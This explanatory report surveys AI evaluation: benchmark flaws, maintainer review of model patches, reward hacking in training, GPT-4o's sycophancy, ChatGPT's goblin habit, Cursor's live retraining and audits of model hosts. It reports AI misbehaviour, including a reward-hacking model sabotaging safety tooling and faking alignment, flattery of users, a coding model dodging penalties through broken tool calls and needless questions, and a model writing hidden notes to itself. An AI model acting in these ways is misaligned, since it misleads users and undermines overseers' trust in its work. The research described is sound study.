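Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one.

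Serious flaws affected 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5% of all audited problems, the tests required a specific implementation that was not in the description. For example, one set of tests imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct fix without that function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

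The flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark (82 of 500). A model that solved all the other problems but none of these would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Further progress would therefore depend increasingly on passing tests that a good solution might fail.

A model can also pass such tests because it has already seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced it. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text. A model that passes this way has not necessarily broken any rule, but its pass is a poor guide to how it would handle new work.

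OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Reviewers working with AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. The top score had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores above 70% is passing some of the broken ones, whether because the tests are too weak, it guessed what they required, or it had seen the solution.

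The engineers identified weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. Both figures may be too low because the reviewers examined only tasks that an automatic filter had selected. The filter worked partly by looking at failed attempts, so it could miss tasks whose tests wrongly pass every attempt.

### What maintainers would accept

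Code that passes its tests can still be unsuitable for a real project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (10 March 2026) measured how often this happens. Four maintainers of three of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They decided whether they would merge each change (add it to the project) without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

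About 56% of the models' changes passed the tests, but the maintainers would have merged only about 21%, counting every change that failed the tests as a rejection. Some of this gap exists because reviewers are strict and inconsistent. The maintainers approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted.

METR therefore divided the models' merge rate by 68%, which raises it to about 31% and reduces the gap from 35 percentage points to 24. The published margin of error does not include the uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline comes from 47 changes, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would still leave a substantial gap of about 18 to 30 points.

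The maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests mainly because they did not fix the problem, broke other code, or were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could catch the first two faults, but the third is mostly about code quality, which the tests did not measure. Claude Opus 4 passed review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

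METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks and ignored missing tests, which made their standard more lenient. The models are now old, and METR found only weak evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores.

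METR's and OpenAI's results on tests that reject valid work seem to conflict. The maintainers in METR's study also reviewed 31 changes to 27 problems that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one problem. But OpenAI had selected problems that o3 often failed, and its reviewers asked whether the tests could reject a working solution, while METR asked whether a particular failed change was good enough to merge. A change can fail because of an unfair test and still have other faults that would lead a maintainer to reject it.

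### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may also learn to misbehave elsewhere. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). They taught a pretrained model about ways to exploit test software, either through additional training documents or its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating, taken from Anthropic's real training programme.

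The model learned to exploit the tests, as expected. At about the same time, it began to do worse on tests of unrelated misbehaviour, which its training had not directly rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning included pretending to be better aligned than it was.

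The researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits and chose tasks where the exploits worked, so the experiment does not measure how often this happens in ordinary training. It does show that a weak grader can cause problems beyond bad code.

Ordinary safety training on chat conversations only partly solved the problem, because the model then behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed this. Preventing the reward hacking worked, as did safety training on a wider range of situations. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable also helped. It still exploited them almost every time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers' explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions learns to associate its own behaviour with other kinds of wrongdoing,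 and that giving it permission removes the association.

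## Reports from models trained for real users

Most experiments on training against graders used small, unreleased models. Developers' reports cover products with millions of users, but they rarely include a comparison that isolates the cause of a problem. OpenAI has published reports on two unwanted tendencies in ChatGPT, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described problems with a model it retrains every few hours on its customers' behaviour. In the Cursor case and one of the OpenAI cases, part of the reward came from users.

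### User reactions as a grader

Chat products let users mark a reply with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or an emoji. Most replies get no mark, so to use these reactions in training, a developer can build a reward model that predicts them for any reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the heart emojis that people left on messages from Meta's AI assistant. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in their million training examples.

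Users' reactions depend on more than the quality of a reply. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It reports that users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common, so a reward model that predicts thumbs-up learns to favour flattery. Users also tend to rate the final answer rather than a clarifying question that came before it, which teaches the reward model to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. Nie and colleagues therefore use these predictions only as additional scores when selecting training examples, not as a reward in reinforcement learning.

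### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, using an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the predicted user rating is 0.3 for the frank reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the user rating has 10% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.75 to 0.63. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.60. The flattering reply wins at any weight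 above 25%, even though neither signal's scores have changed. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

User feedback was probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the problem in combination with the others. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI has not reported retraining the model without the new user-feedback signal, which would have separated its effect from those of the other changes.

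OpenAI's standard tests and A/B tests had generally looked good before the release. The A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model while others kept the old one, measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will also do well in a test that counts them. The A/B tests were a poor reference grader because they shared this error with the training reward.

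Staff who tried the model were less satisfied, though accounts of their objections differ. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Four employees said the version had done well in A/B tests partly because its users were more likely to return each day. In both accounts, OpenAI released the model because the measurements looked good. Its release process did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

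The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April, and users complained at once. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

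Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and that the company kept it because of its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. If the March version was already sycophantic, the reward added in April cannot fully explain the problem.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

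A year later, OpenAI reported a much less serious habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward for ChatGPT's optional Nerdy personality, whose instructions asked for playful language.

People noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins before any automatic test detected it. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. The check showed that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming. It investigated further when users and staff noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4.

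The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with this personality as without it. To find out why, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

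Creatures had an advantage in 76.2% of datasets, but this figure does not show how large the advantage was. Because the comparison was between outputs for the same task, the advantage can't be explained by some tasks suiting goblins better. But outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was meant to encourage, so the comparison does not prove that the words themselves raised the score.

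Even a small advantage can matter, because GRPO divides it by the standard deviation, which can magnify it. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as Cursor's reason for leaving the division out. OpenAI has not said whether its algorithm had this problem.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins also increased in other conversations. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. For example, if mentions tripled from 1 in 100 replies to 3 in 100 with the instructions, they might also triple from 1 in 8,000 to 3 in 8,000 without them. The same model writes both sets of replies, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in another.

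Reusing the model's outputs could then strengthen the habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful replies, some of which contain goblins, so goblins become more common in rollouts. Developers then fine-tune the model on some of these rollouts, and its later rollouts contain even more goblins. Removing the reward does not stop this process if the examples remain in the training data.

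OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with unusual numbers of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used more creature words than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. This fits OpenAI's explanation, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so the reward may also have affected it directly.

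No evaluation score fell because of the goblins. An answer that mentions a goblin can still be correct and helpful, so a test that grades answers one at a time is unlikely to mark it down. The problem shows up only when someone counts the word across many answers, and nobody had thought to do that before the complaints. The simple monitor in Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted biases had the same weakness, since it also checked samples one at a time.

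OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5, it added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, that suppressed the habit of mentioning creatures without removing it from the model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints the instruction, which was never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

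### Retraining a coding model every few hours

Cursor uses its customers' behaviour much more directly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer, its coding model, on real use. Cursor releases a version, collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it, and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for serious regressions, and releases the new version if the results are good. Because the cycle takes about five hours, the training data comes from the current version of the model, or nearly so, which reduces the risk of overoptimisation.

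Users don't rate every edit in an ordinary coding session, so Cursor has to infer whether they were satisfied. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, explain two measures the company uses to compare versions of the software around its models. One is the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's project after a fixed time. For the other, a language model reads the user's next message. A request for the next feature suggests that the code worked, and a pasted error report suggests that it did not.

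An A/B test of Composer 1.5 used similar measures. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures and do not say whether the first two are relative changes or percentage points.

Cursor also reports two cases of reward hacking. In one, the problem involved tool calls, which Composer has to make in a valid format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, and Composer began making broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose a success gains 1 point, a failure loses 1 point, and the model succeeds at a type of task 20% of the time. A valid attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call neither gains nor loses points. Training makes the failed attempts less likely,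 and some of that probability can shift to broken calls, which it never penalises. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

In the other case, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it did not write. A good coding assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous, but a flaw in the reward meant that it kept favouring questions however many Composer asked. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

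This kind of hacking can inflate one of Cursor's measures of quality, the share of edits that users keep. Suppose users make 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones, and keep 90% of the easy edits and 50% of the hard ones. If the model attempts everything, users keep 74 of 100 edits. If it responds to every hard request with a question instead of an edit, they keep 54 of 60, or 90%. The share rises by 16 points, although users get 20 fewer useful edits. The published A/B results do not include the share of requests that led to an edit, so they cannot rule out a small effect of this kind.

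### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on real use gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, but argue that hacks are harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score, whereas real users want to get something done and will object if the model doesn't help. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, and that each attempted hack reveals a flaw to fix.

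The GPT-4o case partly supports this argument. OpenAI's standard tests had missed the model's flattery, and real users exposed it within days by complaining in public. But users' thumbs-up ratings had helped cause the problem, and the ratings and usage data from the A/B tests had supported releasing the model. Whether users expose a hack therefore depends on which kinds of feedback the developer uses.

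Han and colleagues' experiment shows this more clearly because their three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model differed only in the weight that training gave to predicted hearts. They tested each version on real users, with at least a million prompts per version. The helpfulness scores come from a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' judgements.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
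|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart when they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every turn, even when the user gave no sign of leaving. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A developer who looked only at hearts would have chosen the version with the most obvious reward hacking.

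Before this training, the heart predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users across ten earlier models, none of which had been directly optimised for hearts. The predictor still correctly ranked the three new versions by how many hearts they would get, but this ranking was no longer a good guide to how helpful they were.

A live test can reveal that a reward model has stopped predicting what users will do. In Nie and colleagues' work on social chat, the reward model preferred version 12 of the chat model to its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, well above the usual 50% to 65%. In the A/B test, however, the measure of how many people used the product rose by only 0.05%, and the measure of how much they used it fell by 2.9%. The chat model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model's predictions. Another warning sign was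 that the reward model preferred version 12 on only 43.7% of a separate set of prompts from internal testing. Nie and colleagues now treat any preference rate above 65% as a danger sign.

Cursor's argument is therefore strongest when the reward model mispredicts how users will behave. It is much weaker when the prediction is right but the behaviour is a poor measure of quality, as with hearts and goodbyes. This is less of a problem in coding, because users often find out quickly that code doesn't run, whereas someone who receives flattering advice may never learn that it was bad. But users can keep code with a fault they haven't noticed. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour, so a problem that appears a month later would come too late to affect that reward.

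Neither of Composer's hacks is a good example of users correcting the reward. When the model made a broken tool call, Cursor discarded the example, so the call could frustrate a user without producing a penalty. Cursor caught the needless questions by monitoring how often the model edited code. Monitoring can also catch hacks in simulated training. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report*, staff noticed during such training that the model had begun to write long reasoning in code comments, or to ignore every tool except the terminal. They added rewards to correct behaviours of this kind.

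### How much published incidents can show

These reports show that reward signals can cause unwanted behaviour in major products, despite testing by experienced developers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. The reports cannot show how often this happens, because a case is reported only if developers notice the problem, find its cause and decide to publish it. User complaints alone don't identify the cause, since faults in the software that serves a model can also make its answers worse. Incidents that are amusing or visible to the public, like the flattery and the goblins, are probably more likely to be published than those only staff saw.

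OpenAI has since tried to publish incidents sooner. Pearl (2026) reports in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* that the company introduced a disclosure framework in September 2026 and published reports of six incidents from the previous six months alongside it. In one, an unreleased model wrote what amounted to hidden instructions to itself while summarising its progress on long tasks. This happened in 27 cases during training. OpenAI says that it will publish such reports even before it has fully explained or fixed the behaviour. This should make more unexplained cases public, but OpenAI still decides which to disclose.

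## Testing deployed endpoints with fixed question sets

A deployed model's answers can get worse without any change to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. This is easiest to see with open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. Two endpoints advertised as the same model may give answers of very different quality, and grading their answers to a fixed set of questions can measure the difference.

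### Why the same weights give different answers

Hosts run models on an inference engine, a program that loads the weights and generates text. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five engines and a reference implementation, with the same hardware, prompts and requested settings. The largest gap was for a 7B DeepSeek model on GSM8K, which scored 78.5% on the reference implementation and 61.9% on Ollama, a popular engine. Two hidden defaults explain much of this gap. Ollama added an extra token to the start of each prompt, and removing it raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Ollama also penalised repetition, which hurts step-by-step reasoning, and turning the penalty off raised accuracy by 11.7 points.

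Rounding also changes answers. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010. Engines add numbers in different orders to save time. The differences are tiny, but when two next words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and that changes the rest of the answer. Pape and colleagues found no optimisation of this kind that consistently raised or lowered scores. Many hosts also reduce precision to save memory, using a method called quantisation that stores each weight in fewer bits (4 instead of 16, for example).

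Epoch AI, a research organisation, found faults unrelated to arithmetic when it tested several open models through different hosts. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and some cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised. The service that forwarded requests to Amazon Bedrock did not pass on the requested reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks, so OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b performed the same there at all three levels. Hosts also served GLM-4.6, a new model at the time, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3.

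Tool calls are especially fragile. The model writes a call as text in a format it learned in training, and the host's software converts this text into a command. If the software expects a slightly different format, a correct call fails.

### The gpt-oss comparison

The problem became widely known in August 2025, when the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b. It ran the 2025 AIME, a 30-question mathematics contest, 32 times on each endpoint at high reasoning effort. The median score was 93.3% at six hosts, 80.0% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells compressed models. Willison (2025) reports these results in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*.

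A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running an old version of the inference engine vLLM, which ignored the reasoning setting and ran every request at medium effort. Azure fixed this, and by 20 August it scored 93.3%. Groq also reached 93.3%, up from 86.7%. At Azure, at least, a public score had exposed a fault, and fixing it improved the service for every customer. Amazon's score fell from 83.3% to 80.0% over the same days, a difference of one question.

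### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) added a reference deployment when it launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index on 4 August 2026, because comparing hosts with each other cannot show how well the model should perform. The company runs the official weights on its own servers, following the developer's recommendations, and gives the same three tests to the reference and to every endpoint. The table follows the company's *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*.

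| Test | Questions | Repeats | Faults that can lower the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4-500 (tool calls) | 500 | 3 | Limits on tools, faulty parsing or formatting of calls |
| HLE-250 (hard academic questions) | 250 | 10 | Output limits, reduced reasoning effort, low precision |
| AA-LCR-25 (reasoning over long documents) | 25 | 25 (10 at launch) | Short context windows, truncated input, empty replies |

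The index is the average of three ratios:

$$I = \frac{100}{3}\left(\frac{a_1}{r_1}+\frac{a_2}{r_2}+\frac{a_3}{r_3}\right)$$

where $a_i$ is the endpoint's accuracy on test $i$ and $r_i$ is the reference's. An endpoint that matches the reference scores 100. The average can hide a serious fault in one area. On gpt-oss-120b, some endpoints scored 22% on tool calls when the reference scored 37%, a ratio of 0.59. If such an endpoint matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would still be 86.

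Using ratios also reduces the effect of grading errors. In version 1.1, Artificial Analysis corrected the answer keys for two of the 25 long-document questions. A wrong key lowers both the endpoint's score and the reference's, so the ratio cancels out much of the error.

Each result has a 95% confidence interval, which reflects how much scores vary between repeats and includes the uncertainty in the reference's score. For a single test, the margin of error on an average score is about 2.5 times the standard deviation between runs with 3 repeats, 0.7 times with 10, and 0.4 times with 25. Three repeats are enough for the tool-call test because each run averages over 500 tasks. More repeats make the result more precise only for the chosen questions, so running 25 questions 25 times gives little evidence of how an endpoint would handle other documents. Even if 40 endpoints all truly matched the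 reference, about two would fall outside the interval by chance.

In the launch results, the main problem for GLM-5.2 was limits on output length, which cut the model off before it finished reasoning. The endpoints with the tightest limits scored half the reference's mark or less on HLE-250. For gpt-oss-120b, endpoints differed mainly in how they handled tool calls, and some produced far fewer reasoning tokens than others at the same requested setting. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own scored slightly above it. A reference deployment is one careful way of running the model, so an endpoint can score higher.

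Low-scoring endpoints generally produced short outputs. The lowest-scoring ones produced roughly half as many tokens as the reference, as one would expect if they cut reasoning short. Customers can therefore get an early warning by counting tokens, without grading answers. But the link is not exact. In Pape and colleagues' experiment, the DeepSeek model's answers to science questions were over 9,000 tokens shorter on Ollama than on the reference, while accuracy fell only from 33% to 27%. Some of the missing text may have been repetition, which this model is prone to.

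Artificial Analysis chose subsets that overweight hard questions and separate endpoints well. This makes the index sensitive to faults, but it probably exaggerates the difference a customer would notice on easier work. The results also describe each endpoint only on the date it was tested, and a host can change its software the next day.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Model developers have their own reason to check hosts, because users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, released a set of tests for this purpose in April 2026. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores for an earlier model, K2 Thinking. Many of these came from wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot began to enforce the right ones in its own service. It then found widespread differences between that service and other hosts'.

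| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the endpoint enforces the required settings (the other tests start only after a pass) |
| OCRBench | Whether image input works at all, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Whether the endpoint prepares varied images correctly |
| AIME 2025 | Long answers, which reveal caching bugs and damage from quantisation that short tests miss |
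| K2VV ToolCall | Whether the model calls tools when it should, and in a valid format |
| SWE-Bench | A complete coding task with an agent |

The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, or 240 processor-hours. This is practical before a launch but a lot of computing for a daily check. Moonshot published everything except the coding test, which depends on a separate sandbox. It also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do, works with inference engine developers to fix the causes, and plans a public leaderboard.

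### Comparing outputs without grading them

A customer can also test whether an endpoint's replies come from the same probability distribution as the reference's, without asking whether they are good. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several replies to each prompt from both sources and measure how similar the replies are, by the number of positions at which two texts agree. The distance between the sources is

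$$D = \overline{k}_{RR} + \overline{k}_{EE} - 2\,\overline{k}_{RE}$$

where $\overline{k}_{RR}$ is the average similarity between two reference replies, $\overline{k}_{EE}$ is the average between two endpoint replies, and $\overline{k}_{RE}$ is the average between one of each. Suppose these are 30%, 40% and 28%. The distance is then 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.56 = 0.14. To find out whether chance could explain it, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and counts how often the distance comes out as large.

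With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test detected changes such as quantisation and watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%. The researchers applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and it flagged 11. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the paper states that no provider saw the results before publication.

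A flagged endpoint is not necessarily a worse one. On a set of coding problems, the distance between two sources explained only 39% of the variation in how far their accuracy differed. Honest hosts also choose different sampling settings and standing instructions, which change the distribution without any substitution. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that tolerates such choices. It measures how surprising each reply is to the advertised model:

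$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (the negative logarithm of its probability), and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of that surprise if the model itself had generated the text. Legitimate settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first adjusts for a common shift. It then counts replies with $z$ above 3, which are more likely to come from another model.

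Mei and colleagues simulated hosts that secretly sent 10% of requests to a different model. With 200 requests, the test caught at least 69% of such hosts in 13 of 16 settings and wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. They also adapted two older methods to tolerate the same honest settings, but neither caught any hosts in the main comparisons on short replies. One was the test from *Model Equality Testing*. The other, from Zhu, Ye and colleagues' *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), ranks an endpoint's reply among many from the reference. If the endpoint and the reference are the same, every rank is equally likely.

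Each method has blind spots. *API-TAIL* caught the previous release of a Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform, at most 7% of the time on long replies. It also rarely flagged endpoints with 4-bit weights on short replies. None of the methods that Zhu and colleagues tried could reliably detect 8-bit versions of two models. The choice of prompt matters too. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the number of requests needed to catch a partial substitution as

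$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon q}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the share of requests that go to the substitute, $q$ is the chance that a substituted reply looks suspicious, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of missing the substitution. For a small Qwen model in 4-bit form, $q$ was 0.42 on a prompt with many plausible answers. If 10% of requests go to the substitute and $\delta$ is 5%, $m$ is about 72. On a more predictable prompt $q$ was only 0.06, about the same as the rate of false alarms.

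An auditor can use fewer queries by choosing each prompt based on the earlier replies. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) describes such an audit. The audit needed 23 to 50 queries to detect models substituted for a small Qwen model when the substitutes handled 30% of all queries, or half of the queries on certain topics. It needed more when the auditor had guessed the wrong substitute.

Distribution tests beat quality graders at detecting small or partial changes. Suppose the advertised model answers 80% of questions correctly, and the host sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model that answers 60% correctly. Overall accuracy falls to 78%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, a tester would need to ask the endpoint and the reference about 6,500 independent questions each, or fewer if both get the same questions. A pass/fail grader records only whether a reply is right, so it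 also misses changes that cancel out. On Ollama, 27% of the DeepSeek model's answers to the mathematics problems differed from the reference's, although accuracy fell by only 17 points.

Distribution tests also work on tasks with no answer key, such as writing, and sounding convincing does not help a reply pass. But they do not show whether a change is harmful. *API-TAIL* flagged one endpoint in 79% to 99% of audits because its host added standing instructions, which the host had openly documented. A sensible procedure is to use a distribution test to detect a change and a quality grader to find out whether it matters.

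### Hosts that optimise for the test

Hosts compete for customers, so they have a reason to raise a public accuracy score. They can fix faults, as Azure did, or treat the test differently from ordinary traffic. For example, a host could recognise the tester's account or the benchmark's questions and send those requests to a full-precision model, while sending everyone else's to a cheaper version. The endpoint would then score 100 on the index regardless of the quality its customers received.

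Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, which mainly covers speed tests, forbids hosts from doing this. The company also sends identical requests from its main account and from independent accounts, and investigates any material differences in the results. It can delist a host that breaks the rules, or expose it publicly. Comparing accounts is a good way to catch a host that recognises the tester's account, but it would not catch one that recognises the questions, because all the accounts send the same ones.

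The Endpoint Accuracy Index uses fixed versions of its three tests so that results stay comparable over time, and two of the tests draw on well-known public benchmarks. Rotating the questions would make them harder to recognise, but it would add cost because the reference deployment would also have to answer each new set. Changes in difficulty would mostly cancel out, though, because the index is a ratio and both scores would be affected.

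A private question is reliably secret only the first time it is used, because the host receives it and can store it. Even on first use, a host might recognise a test by its style or by a burst of similar requests. Asking each prompt ten times, as in *Model Equality Testing*, produces an obvious pattern. Mei and colleagues instead sent each prompt once and drew many prompts from real conversations, which are much harder to tell apart from normal use. Grading users' own conversations would avoid test questions, but those conversations have no answer key.

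Researchers have found strong signs that some unofficial resellers substitute other models for the ones they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 24 endpoints from three services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Eleven failed a check that identifies a model by its replies to chosen questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. They caution that a failed identity check is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that lower accuracy alone can have other causes.

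These resellers do not seem to have been gaming the test, since MedQA is public and a host that recognised its questions would have had reason to answer them well. There seems to be no publicly documented case of a host giving better answers to a quality test than to its customers. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a host that did it successfully would look like one that serves the model faithfully.

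## Scoring live traffic

Developers also grade a sample of an endpoint's real responses to learn how well it answers customers. They remove private data, score the responses with a grader, watch for a drop in the average score, and ask people to examine suspicious cases. Some of these cases become new tests or training examples.

### Choosing requests and removing private data

Databricks' *Set up production monitoring*, documentation for a monitoring service, recommends running safety graders on all traffic but expensive LLM judges on only 5% to 20% of it. Developers can grade single responses or whole conversations. Grading a whole conversation can reveal faults that no single response shows, such as later responses that don't reflect the model's earlier decisions. LangChain, which makes tools for language model applications, by default treats a conversation as complete after ten minutes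 without activity.

Filtering which requests are graded can hide the faults that a monitor should find. One of Databricks' examples grades only the requests that completed successfully. If an endpoint starts to time out on hard requests, those requests drop out of the sample, and the average score can rise while the service gets worse. To catch this, the developer has to count failed requests separately.

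Customers' messages often contain private data, and the grader may run on another company's servers. Langfuse's *Masking sensitive LLM data* describes functions that redact text before it leaves the developer's application. But automatic redaction is unreliable. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, ran 12 redaction tools on synthetic texts with realistic personal details, then had a language model try to recover those details. The risk of re-identification was 44% when identifying details were in a standard form and 69% when they were in unusual forms.

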